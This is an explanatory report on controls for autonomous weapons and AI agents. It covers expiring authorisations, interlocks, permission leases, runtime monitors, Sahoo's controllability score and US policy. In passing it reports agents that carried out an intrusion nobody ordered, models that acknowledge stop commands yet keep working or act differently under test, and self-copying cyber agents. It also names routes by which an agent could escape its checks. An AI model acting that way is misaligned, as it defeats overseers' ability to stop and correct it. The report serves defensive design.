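An expiring authorisation does not protect against an inattentive operator. If the console renews permission automatically, the system checks only that the link works. At the river crossing, the console would have kept renewing the drones' permission while the villagers drove towards the water. Renewing each of the eight drones by hand every minute would take one button press every 7.5 seconds, which would soon become a habit rather than a decision. An expiring authorisation does help an operator who has noticed a mistake, because withholding the next renewal lets the drones' permission lapse even if the enemy is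 jamming the stop command.

The enemy must not be able to change the clock. If the drone gets the time from satellites, false signals could turn the clock back and extend the permission. It is safer for the drone to count the seconds since the last renewal with its own oscillator, and to cancel the permission if its computer restarts. This also works for a ceasefire known in advance. If the ceasefire starts at midnight, a drone launched at 10 p.m. can count down two hours without needing to know the time of day.

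A limit set for each drone does not necessarily hold for the group as a whole. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. Similarly, if eight drones each have permission to destroy one truck, they could make eight attacks when the commander wanted one.

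Software agents can avoid buying the same item twice by reserving it first, in a single step that two agents cannot complete at once. Drones that are out of contact with each other cannot do this, so the commander has to divide up the permissions to attack before launch. For example, the commander can give permission to only one drone and accept that the attack will not happen if the enemy shoots it down.

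### How often self-destruct devices fail

Armies have used self-destructing mines and submunitions (small bomblets scattered by a larger weapon) for decades, so there is evidence of how they perform in war. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined American mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of them self-destructed, which would have left about 12 duds among the roughly 118,000 used. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977 duds.

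The Pentagon called the contractor's data unreliable, and part of it does look wrong. The contractor listed 746 duds of an anti-tank mine called RAAM, but American forces had recorded firing only 432 of them. The figures for the Gator, an air-dropped system that supplied nearly all the mines, do not have this problem. The contractor found 1,046 Gator duds, and American forces reported dropping 116,770 Gator mines. Even if there were no other duds, about 0.9% of the Gator mines failed, roughly 90 times the claimed rate.

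Unrecorded mine drops by American forces, which some experts suggested as an explanation, are unlikely to account for the gap. At the claimed rate, it would take more than ten million Gator mines to produce 1,046 duds, but American forces took only about 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the war. A Pentagon mine official who visited the clearance work also thought the contractor's records were thorough.

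The Pentagon's test results may still have been accurate. Testers at a proving ground had used almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and found no live ones afterwards. By the 3/*n* rule for clean test records, this puts the failure rate under those conditions below about 0.005%. Part of the difference may be that the testers looked for live mines, while the contractor counted every unexploded mine. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that the duds could have exploded if disturbed.

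Other American figures were also far higher than 0.01%. A 1998 Army field manual said that 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. A 2000 Army study found dud rates of over 7% for RAAM mines with short-duration fuzes and over 10% for those with long-duration fuzes. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, though the testers classed only one as a dud that could explode.

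Submunitions performed even worse. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines the M85 bomblet, which Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. Many experts considered it the most reliable of its kind, and its claimed failure rate was below 1%. At the three sites with the best data, 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the bomblets failed. The study appeared during negotiations on a cluster munitions treaty, and the Norwegian government, which paid for it, had already suspended use of its own M85s. But King and colleagues counted conservatively, for instance by leaving out cases where the whole container had failed to open properly.

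The M85 bomblet has a self-destruct device in case its main fuze fails, but the same damage often disabled both. If each fails 10% of the time, 1% of bomblets remain as duds when the failures are independent, but 10% do when the same damage always causes both. In many of the duds that King and colleagues examined, the launch or a nearby explosion had damaged the bomblet before it could arm, so neither device could work. Tests had missed much of the problem because they took place on hard ground, where the main fuze usually worked and the self-destruct device was rarely needed.

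The mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid argues in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) that no newer design changes these conclusions. The charity also campaigns against cluster munitions, but simple arithmetic supports its point about scale, since even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds from all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006.

These percentages probably don't apply directly to drones, which don't have to survive being fired from a gun and can test their circuits in flight. The evidence is more useful as a warning that failure rates in war can be ten or a hundred times those in tests, and that a backup adds little if the same damage can disable it too.

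A self-destruct timer can hurt people even when it works. American mines explode at between 80% and 100% of their set time, so one set for 15 days may go off up to three days early. In March 2026, Iranian state media showed images of what experts identified as American Gator mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and the US military declined to comment. According to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*, these mines can be set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but sometimes fail to.

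Self-deactivation is simpler because it only requires a battery to run down. American mines are supposed to lose power within 120 days, and the Pentagon claims this works more than 99.999% of the time. A dead battery disables the mine's electronics but leaves the explosive in place. Members of the clearance teams in Kuwait believed some Gator duds had exploded without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

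### Interlocks on arming and firing

A hardware interlock blocks arming or firing until a physical condition is met, whatever the software commands. American scatterable mines need two signals before they arm. One is usually physical, such as acceleration or spin, and the other is electronic. A table from the Federation of American Scientists lists acceleration and spin for an artillery-fired mine, and the removal of a pin plus an electrical signal for the Gator mine. A software fault could not meet both conditions for an artillery-fired mine in a warehouse, because the mine would not be spinning.

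The mines also wait between 45 seconds and two minutes before arming, so that they can come to rest and the aircraft or vehicle that laid them can leave. They then test their own circuits, and about 0.5% fail and self-destruct immediately.

Engineers could fit similar devices to a drone. A safety pin that a soldier removes by hand would prevent the warhead from arming in storage, and a switch that closes only at flying speed would prevent it from arming on the ground. Neither would stop a wrong attack in flight, because the pin would already be out and the switch closed. Engineers could address that by building an expiring authorisation into the hardware. The firing circuit might draw power from a capacitor that slowly loses its charge, and only a separate receiver could recharge it after a valid renewal. If renewals stopped, the warhead would lose the power to fire even if the main computer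 kept sending the command.

This works only if the main computer cannot recharge the capacitor itself. Otherwise a single fault in that computer could satisfy every condition, and two interlocks would be no better than one. Extra interlocks also add ways for a weapon to fail when the commander needs it, so, like a short permission, they prevent some right attacks as well as some wrong ones.

### Permissions held outside the model

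The same separation can limit a weapon that a language model controls. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez points out that a model acts only through the program that runs it. A model told to send an email only produces a request, which a program with access to the email account must then carry out. People can therefore stop the system by withdrawing a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, even if the model writes that it refuses to shut down. Perez concludes that a stop should rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

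On a drone, the model might produce the request "attack vehicle 4". A separate program would check that the permission is still valid, that the vehicle is inside the area and that the drone has not used up its permitted attacks. It would pass the command to the firing circuit only if all three checks succeeded. The geofence in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials worked similarly, in that the server blocked commands to leave the area regardless of what led the model to send them.

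The safest permission to withhold is one the mission does not need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes using the text of an agent's task to determine which permissions it needs, and issuing only those. It argues that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that was never issued. A drone sent only to observe a road does not need the code that arms its warhead, and removing the warhead as well would make the drone safer still.

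That argument fails if the agent can get the credential some other way. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) proposes giving agents "leases", permissions that cover one task, expire, and allow only what they list. If managers stop issuing leases and cancel the existing ones, agents cannot make further changes. This guarantee holds only if every important action goes through the checking program and nobody can forge a lease. A shared password or a tool that bypasses the program would break it. On a drone, the weak point could be a maintenance port, or a model with permission to edit the checking program's files.

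Cancelling a permission also takes a message, so a drone out of contact needs permissions that expire without one. Neither cancellation nor expiry undoes what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that withdrawing access cannot recall information that someone has already received. If an agent has sent a target's coordinates to an artillery battery, removing the agent's permissions will not stop the battery from firing.

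The checking program also relies on accurate information, so if the model supplies both the target's label and the request to attack, a wrong label passes the check. The program would also have allowed the attack at the river crossing, which broke none of the rules it checks.

### Whether a rogue weapon runs out of supplies

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that a physical weapon's need for fuel, ammunition and maintenance limits the harm it can do, even if people lose control of it. They therefore compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident rather than a catastrophe.

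Fuel and ammunition limit what a single drone can do, even if its software fails. A drone with two missiles and fuel for an hour can make at most two missile attacks, all within that hour. This limit works without a clock, position data or a communications link. It is much looser for a warship with dozens of missiles, or for a thousand drones with the same fault. Fuel doesn't limit how long a mine like CAPTOR can wait, because the mine uses none while waiting. Even a few shots can make the enemy fire back, and the enemy's ammunition then adds to the damage. If an army automates refuelling and rearming, it removes the limit altogether.

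Software agents do not have this limit. Dubber and Lazar discuss agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. These agents can copy themselves and attack again without fuel or ammunition. If an agent copied itself once an hour and every copy did the same, there would be almost 17 million copies after a day. Real networks would slow this down because each copy needs a computer to run on, but an agent can run on computers it breaks into.

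When Dubber and Lazar wrote, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the technology was weakest at making independent decisions during the final stage of an attack. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 involved an evaluation rather than a military weapon, but it showed that agents could already carry out a large intrusion that nobody had ordered. According to *The Law of Stop*, about 700 agents took part. The company they attacked, Hugging Face, stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, but this control was of little use until it knew its agents were responsible.

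An AI agent that directs physical weapons falls between the two cases. Each drone it launches has limited fuel and ammunition, but the agent can launch another as long as it has permission. The commander can restore the limit by using a program that the agent cannot change to cap the number of launches. No such cap applies to a cyber agent that has copied itself onto computers outside its owner's control. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend research on defences against such agents, and non-digital backups for essential services such as electricity and water.

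## Monitors that restrict a weapon during its mission

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches a weapon's main controller, and restricts it or takes over when a limit is near. Unlike a fixed limit such as a fuel load or a search area, a monitor can respond to what the weapon is about to do.

### How a monitor decides when to take over

Engineers call this method runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a complex primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action, and a monitor predicts where that action would lead. If a backup controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, usually with a simple manoeuvre that engineers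 have checked in advance.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. They therefore define a safe set, *S*, of states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. If *x* is the current state, *p* the proposed action, *b* the backup action and *F*(*x*, *p*) the predicted next state, the switching rule is:

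action taken = *p*, if *F*(*x*, *p*) is in *S*

action taken = *b*, otherwise

Suppose a drone that can hover is flying straight towards a boundary at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, which is 400/10, or 40 metres. The monitor runs ten times a second.

| Distance to boundary | Proposed action | Distance 0.1 seconds later | Distance then needed to stop | Result |
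|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 m | Hold speed | 41 m | 40 m | The action goes ahead |
| 43 m | Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 41 m | 42 m | The backup controller brakes |
| 41 m | Hold speed | 39 m | 40 m | The backup controller brakes |

In the last case, the drone stops one metre short of the boundary. But if a tailwind cuts its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop and ends up nine metres past the boundary. Engineers therefore add a buffer for such errors. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup manoeuvre might be to circle inside the boundary.

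The monitor's guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works, so an army could replace a drone's planning software without verifying the boundary limit again. The monitor must still be correct, a problem Hobbs and colleagues call "who checks the checker". The usual solution is to keep the monitor simple enough to prove correct mathematically. They advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the job alone, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for hackers.

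### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since late 2014. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby radioed the student three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was in much the same position as an operator on the loop with a perfect communications link, since every command arrived but the student could not carry it out.

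Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports 11 F-16 pilots and one F-22 pilot. The counts probably differ because they come from different dates and do not all cover the same aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory developed the system together, so they have an interest in a high number. A few of these pilots might also have recovered without the system.

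According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate in those conditions below about 0.2%. More forces are adopting it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* describes the American navy's plans, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s.

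None of these figures measures how often the system pulls up for no reason in service. Pilots care a great deal about this, and Hobbs and colleagues cite one who thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers count an activation as a nuisance unless it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would work.

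False alarms could be a problem on a weapon too. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly intervenes on one check in 10,000, it will interrupt the mission 3.6 times an hour on average.

Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn Auto GCAS off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. The pilot is the primary controller that Auto GCAS monitors, so the equivalent on a drone would be to let the AI planner turn off its own monitor. This would be dangerous on a weapon because a planner that resisted being stopped could remove the restriction, so only people should be able to turn the monitor off.

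Designers would also have to reconsider what the monitor does when its own information fails. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It is designed not to activate if a system that supports it fails, because bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Doing nothing is reasonable with a pilot on board, but on a drone out of contact it would leave the planner unsupervised. It might be better for a failed monitor on such a drone to end the attack.

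### AI pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force has also tried runtime assurance with AI as the primary controller. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software first flew in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board who could take over (DARPA (2023)). In September 2023, it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. In earlier simulations, AI pilots had beaten humans in all five fights, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not yet learned the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

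The Air Current describes the aircraft's "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and engineers did not change them when they added the AI. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers made over 100,000 lines of changes to the AI software across 21 test flights, often overnight. They could hardly have verified each new version by morning, so these flights demonstrate the main advantage of a monitor that does not depend on the software it monitors.

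The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The aircraft also never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024). These reports are good evidence about the AI and its safeguards working together, but weaker evidence about the AI alone, because they do not show how often the automatic trips activated.

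An aircraft that stays within its limits can still be unpredictable. Aerospace America describes flights in 2025 in which AI agents on the X-62A dodged simulated missiles, and the crew took over if an agent exceeded its safety parameters. One agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose over, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that on early flights pilots found the AI too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot, and engineers corrected this by changing its training.

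In all these tests, the final backup was a person in the cockpit. The standard F-16s that AI agents flew in 2026 also have this backup, since their pilots can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). A drone needs a backup manoeuvre that works with nobody on board.

### Why a simple monitor cannot check a target

The monitors that Hobbs and colleagues describe mostly enforce limits on things that sensors can measure, such as "stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft". "Attack only lawful targets" is not a limit of this kind, because whether an attack is lawful can depend on things that no sensor measures: whether people are trying to surrender, what a building is for, and how much military advantage the commander expects.

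Engineers could give the monitor its own image-recognition software and a rule such as "no attack if the chance that civilians are present is above 5%". They could easily verify that the monitor applies the 5% limit correctly, but not that its software estimates the chance correctly. That software might still catch some of the weapon's recognition mistakes, especially if the two systems were trained differently, but it could not offer the guarantee that a braking calculation can.

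It is often easier to find a safe backup action for preventing an attack than for preventing a collision, because a drone can usually hold its fire. A monitor can also calculate when an attack becomes impossible to call off. Suppose a drone dives vertically at 50 metres a second and can pull out at 40 metres per second squared. It loses about *v*²/*a*, or 62.5 metres, of height while pulling out, so no stop command can work in the last 1.25 seconds of the dive. A monitor could check for valid permission just before that point and abort the dive if there is none.

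Researchers are also applying monitors to higher-level decisions than steering. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A military version could reject a plan that left a drone without enough battery to return. But these are all limits a computer can measure, and the attack at the river crossing broke no such limit.

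### Scoring human control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes monitoring how much control people have over a military AI agent at each moment of its mission, using a score from 0 to 1. This would replace the question of whether a human is "in the loop", which Sahoo thinks treats control as something people either have or lack. The score is based on six measures, one for each way that Sahoo expects control of language-model agents to fail.

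| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure, where 1 is best | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator. | 1 minus the average distance between intended and actual meaning, over a set of orders | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before. | Correction impact ratio, divided by a target | 0.6 |
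| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs what the operator tells it. | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo. | Share of the irreversibility budget left | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date. | 1 minus the time since the last check-in, as a share of the maximum allowed | 0.5 |
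| Cascade severance | One compromised drone makes the others defensive, and they resist correction too. | Swarm coherence score | 0.7 |

The correction impact ratio compares what a drone did with what its operator wanted:

correction impact ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for a large correction, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for a moderate one. The ratio is probably the most useful of the six measures because it doesn't depend on what an agent says about itself. It could detect an agent that acknowledges a stop message and keeps working, as the older OpenAI models did in Munirathinam's tests. But Sahoo measures only the size of each change, so the ratio could still be 1 if an operator orders a 90-degree turn left and the drone turns 90 degrees right.

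Under an irreversibility budget, every action has a score from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as sending an authorisation to release a weapon). The agent adds up its scores and must ask for new permission when the total reaches a limit the commander has set. The swarm as a whole also has a budget.

The swarm coherence score is the share of drones that answer the latest control probe correctly and behave consistently with their orders. A control probe is a small, harmless correction, such as moving a sensor slightly, that tests whether an agent still obeys. Sahoo says agents must not be able to tell probes from ordinary commands. That may be hard to ensure, since some language models behave differently when told they are being tested.

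The control quality score is the lowest of the six measures:

control quality score = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

The score determines how much the agents may do. Sahoo wants software outside the agent to enforce the restrictions, so that the agent cannot reason its way around them.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
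| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more check-ins and probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions, with the irreversibility budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position, with permission needed for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Return to base, hold position or power down |

### Eight surveillance drones

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. At minute 23, the enemy feeds them false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three drones accept the data. At minute 28, the commander tells all eight to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, so the swarm drops to the restricted level. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from trusted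 sources. By minute 45, the swarm is back to normal.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Beliefs | Budget left | Check-in | Swarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given | 0.86 |

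Using the minimum of the six measures matters here because their average at minute 28 is 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions while one of them was ignoring most of an order.

The scenario is invented, so the recovery is not evidence that the framework would work. Sahoo chose the numbers and the thresholds between levels, and acknowledges that the measures need calibrating against real agents. An experiment could run such agents on many simulated missions to test whether the score usually falls before they disobey an important order.

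### Checking the scores

The first four scores follow the minimum rule, including 0.58 at minute 28 and 0.71 at minute 33, but the correction measure behind them is less consistent. At minute 28, the drone's correction impact ratio is 0.4 and the measure is 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minutes 0 and 33, the measure equals the ratio, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, at the bottom of the restricted level. Sahoo may have meant the target to vary with the size of the correction, but then the score can change sharply depending on how somebody classifies an order.

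The score of 0.86 at minute 45 does not fit the rule. The irreversibility total only goes up, so the share of the budget left cannot rise above the 0.71 it had fallen to by minute 28 unless the commander adds to the budget. Sahoo's framework allows such an increase, but the scenario doesn't include one. Without it, the score could be at most 0.71, and the swarm would still be at the elevated level.

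The budget also conflicts with the levels. Each drone has a budget of 5 units, and no action uses more than 1. Once a drone has used more than 2, its remaining share is below 0.6, so the score falls to the restricted level and the budget freezes. A drone can therefore never use more than 3 of its 5 units, and the alert at 0.3 can never trigger. Eight drones could use at most 24 units, which is less than the swarm's shared budget of 25. Operators might also start to ignore a score that falls every time the drones do their job. It would be better to enforce the budget separately and leave it out of the score.

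The swarm coherence score has the opposite weakness, because it can stay high when something is badly wrong. At minute 28, one of the eight drones was not following its orders, so by Sahoo's definition the score should arguably have been 0.875 instead of 1. Even 0.875 counts as normal. Two failures lower the score to 0.75, which still doesn't trigger the alert, so it sounds only when three drones stop responding or following orders. The other measures might catch a single failure, but for armed drones it would be safer to sound the alert when any one drone fails than to wait for a share of the swarm to fail.

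### What the score cannot measure

Several of the inputs have no accepted measure. Scoring interpretation, for example, requires putting a number on the distance between two meanings, such as "watch the bridge" and "keep the enemy off the bridge". Sahoo describes doing this before deployment by having a panel of operators write down what each test order means. But in the scenario the interpretation measure changes during the mission, and Sahoo does not explain how anyone would recalculate it in the field.

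The belief measure requires the operator to rate their confidence in each key assessment from 0 to 1. An operator watching eight drones has little time to do this and might copy the drones' own estimates, which would make agreement look perfect. The measure also treats any disagreement between the operator and the agent as a loss of control, even when the agent is right.

This framework would not have made the villagers in the army trucks any safer. The drones interpreted the order as written, and an operator who glanced at the screen would have agreed that the trucks were military, so the measures of interpretation and belief would both have been high. One attack would have used only a fifth of a drone's budget. Because the score measures agreement between people and machines, even when both are wrong, it could have been about 0.8 when the drone fired.

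Much of the score also depends on contact with the operator. If a drone's link is cut, only the irreversibility budget and the time since the last check-in clearly still work. Sahoo would allow a drone that misses a check-in to take only reversible actions. If the maximum time between check-ins were 60 minutes, the score would fall below 0.2 after 48 minutes of silence, and the drone would enter its safe state. This works like an authorisation that expires in stages.

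An enemy can exploit those stages by deliberately lowering the score to make the drones less useful, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". Jamming would lower the score, as would false data that made a good sensor look compromised and led the commander to reset accurate beliefs. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This might work against an enemy who tries to keep the score just above or below a threshold, but not against one who jams every check-in.

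## What laws and military rules require

The main American rules on these controls are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can change it or waive parts of it. The 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original. The update refined an existing review process and added broad ethical principles but still did not forbid autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) notes.

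The 2023 wording may already be out of date. The White House's memorandum of June 5, 2026, allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on September 3. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego raised concerns about the "compressed" timetable and asked what the Pentagon was doing to keep a quick revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

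The 2023 directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes CAPTOR, the Gator mines and the self-copying cyber agents that worry Dubber and Lazar. It probably also excludes a language-model agent that ranks targets for a human staff. CSIS would close this last gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

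The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", which gives it flexibility, since a ship's crew under missile attack has less time to think than the operator of a drone hunting trucks.

A commander can also exercise judgment without keeping control of the weapon. One who studies an area, confirms that it contains no civilian radars and then launches a Harpy has exercised judgment, even though nobody can call the weapon back. The requirement for judgment therefore helps with the first link of the override chain, foreseeing or noticing an error, but does not ensure that a stop command can reach the weapon.

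### When a weapon must stop or ask

A more specific clause requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and any other relevant constraints, consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a drone is allowed to attack inside a marked area until midnight, and the truck it is chasing is about to leave that area. The drone has to break off the attack or request instructions from its operator. If the enemy is jamming communications, it has to break off. The clause secures the fourth link, compliance, without the third, because the drone doesn't need to receive a message.

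Losing contact does not by itself trigger the clause. A drone that is still inside its assigned area at 11 p.m. can keep attacking without contact. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost links. It mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only as possible causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of all failures. Designers can therefore choose any of the usual lost-link behaviours, including continuing the mission, if they can persuade the department that the risk is acceptable.

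The 2012 version was stricter about lost contact. If a drone with semi-autonomous weapons lost contact, it could attack only targets an operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule but covers many of the same cases by requiring a review. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from senior officials.

The stop-or-ask clause would not have saved the villagers at the river crossing. Their trucks crossed inside the patrol area after dark, as the order specified. A lawyer could argue that the attack was still inconsistent with the commander's intentions, but engineers can only program a drone to stop in response to something it detects, and these drones did not detect a problem.

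### Switching a weapon off

The directive also requires the operator's console to show clearly what the operator must do and what the system will do by itself, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Patriot's tactical director lacked something close to this in 2003. These rules help an operator notice an error and act on it. A separate requirement for cybersecurity and protection against tampering makes it harder for an enemy to forge a command, but it doesn't help a genuine command get through jamming.

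For weapons that use AI, the department adds the principle that systems should be "governable", meaning that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Taken literally, this would be difficult for any AI weapon that flies without a communications link, unless an onboard limit can deactivate it. Whether the principle applies also depends on what counts as unintended, since the drones at the crossing did what their designers meant them to do.

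The directive's most demanding wording is in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which must let its operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after the weapon has failed. This is the only place where the directive ties an override to the speed at which damage happens. But the department does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, and senior officials can approve one that nobody can stop after launch. The category matters mainly because some supervised weapons can skip the senior review.

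The June memorandum could change this. It requires the military to ensure that all the AI it adopts is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The updated directive must be consistent with that policy. On a strict reading, an AI weapon would need a working link to its operators until the end of its attack. The words "as needed" also allow a looser reading, under which limits set before launch are enough.

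### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for "unanticipated emergent behavior". After a software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. Officials must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. These are sensible responses to distribution shift and outdated test records, but the directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. It makes them a research priority instead.

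The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, complies with the stop-or-ask clause and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check, among other things, that testers have shown they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new approval. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial change, which matters for software that engineers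 update every night.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

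The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for the systems that leave the least time to get permission, but their operators also have the least time to use a veto. The Patriot, which appears to fit the exemption, killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

The drones at the river crossing would probably need a senior review, because they hunt vehicles rather than defend a base against a sudden attack. The reviewers might ask what happens if civilians use a military truck, and asking could save the villagers. But they would have to think of it long before anyone knew about the crossing. The review helps people foresee errors, but it doesn't help them override or stop the drones once they are operating.

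Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review in the directive's first seven years (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The military may have reviewed weapons in secret, or it may have built few that needed a review.

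The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the design rules, so a weapon rushed into service must still stop or request operator input when it reaches its limits. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

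### The Senate committee's proposal

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added more specific rules to its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft would write the existing review process into law and specify what human judgment requires.

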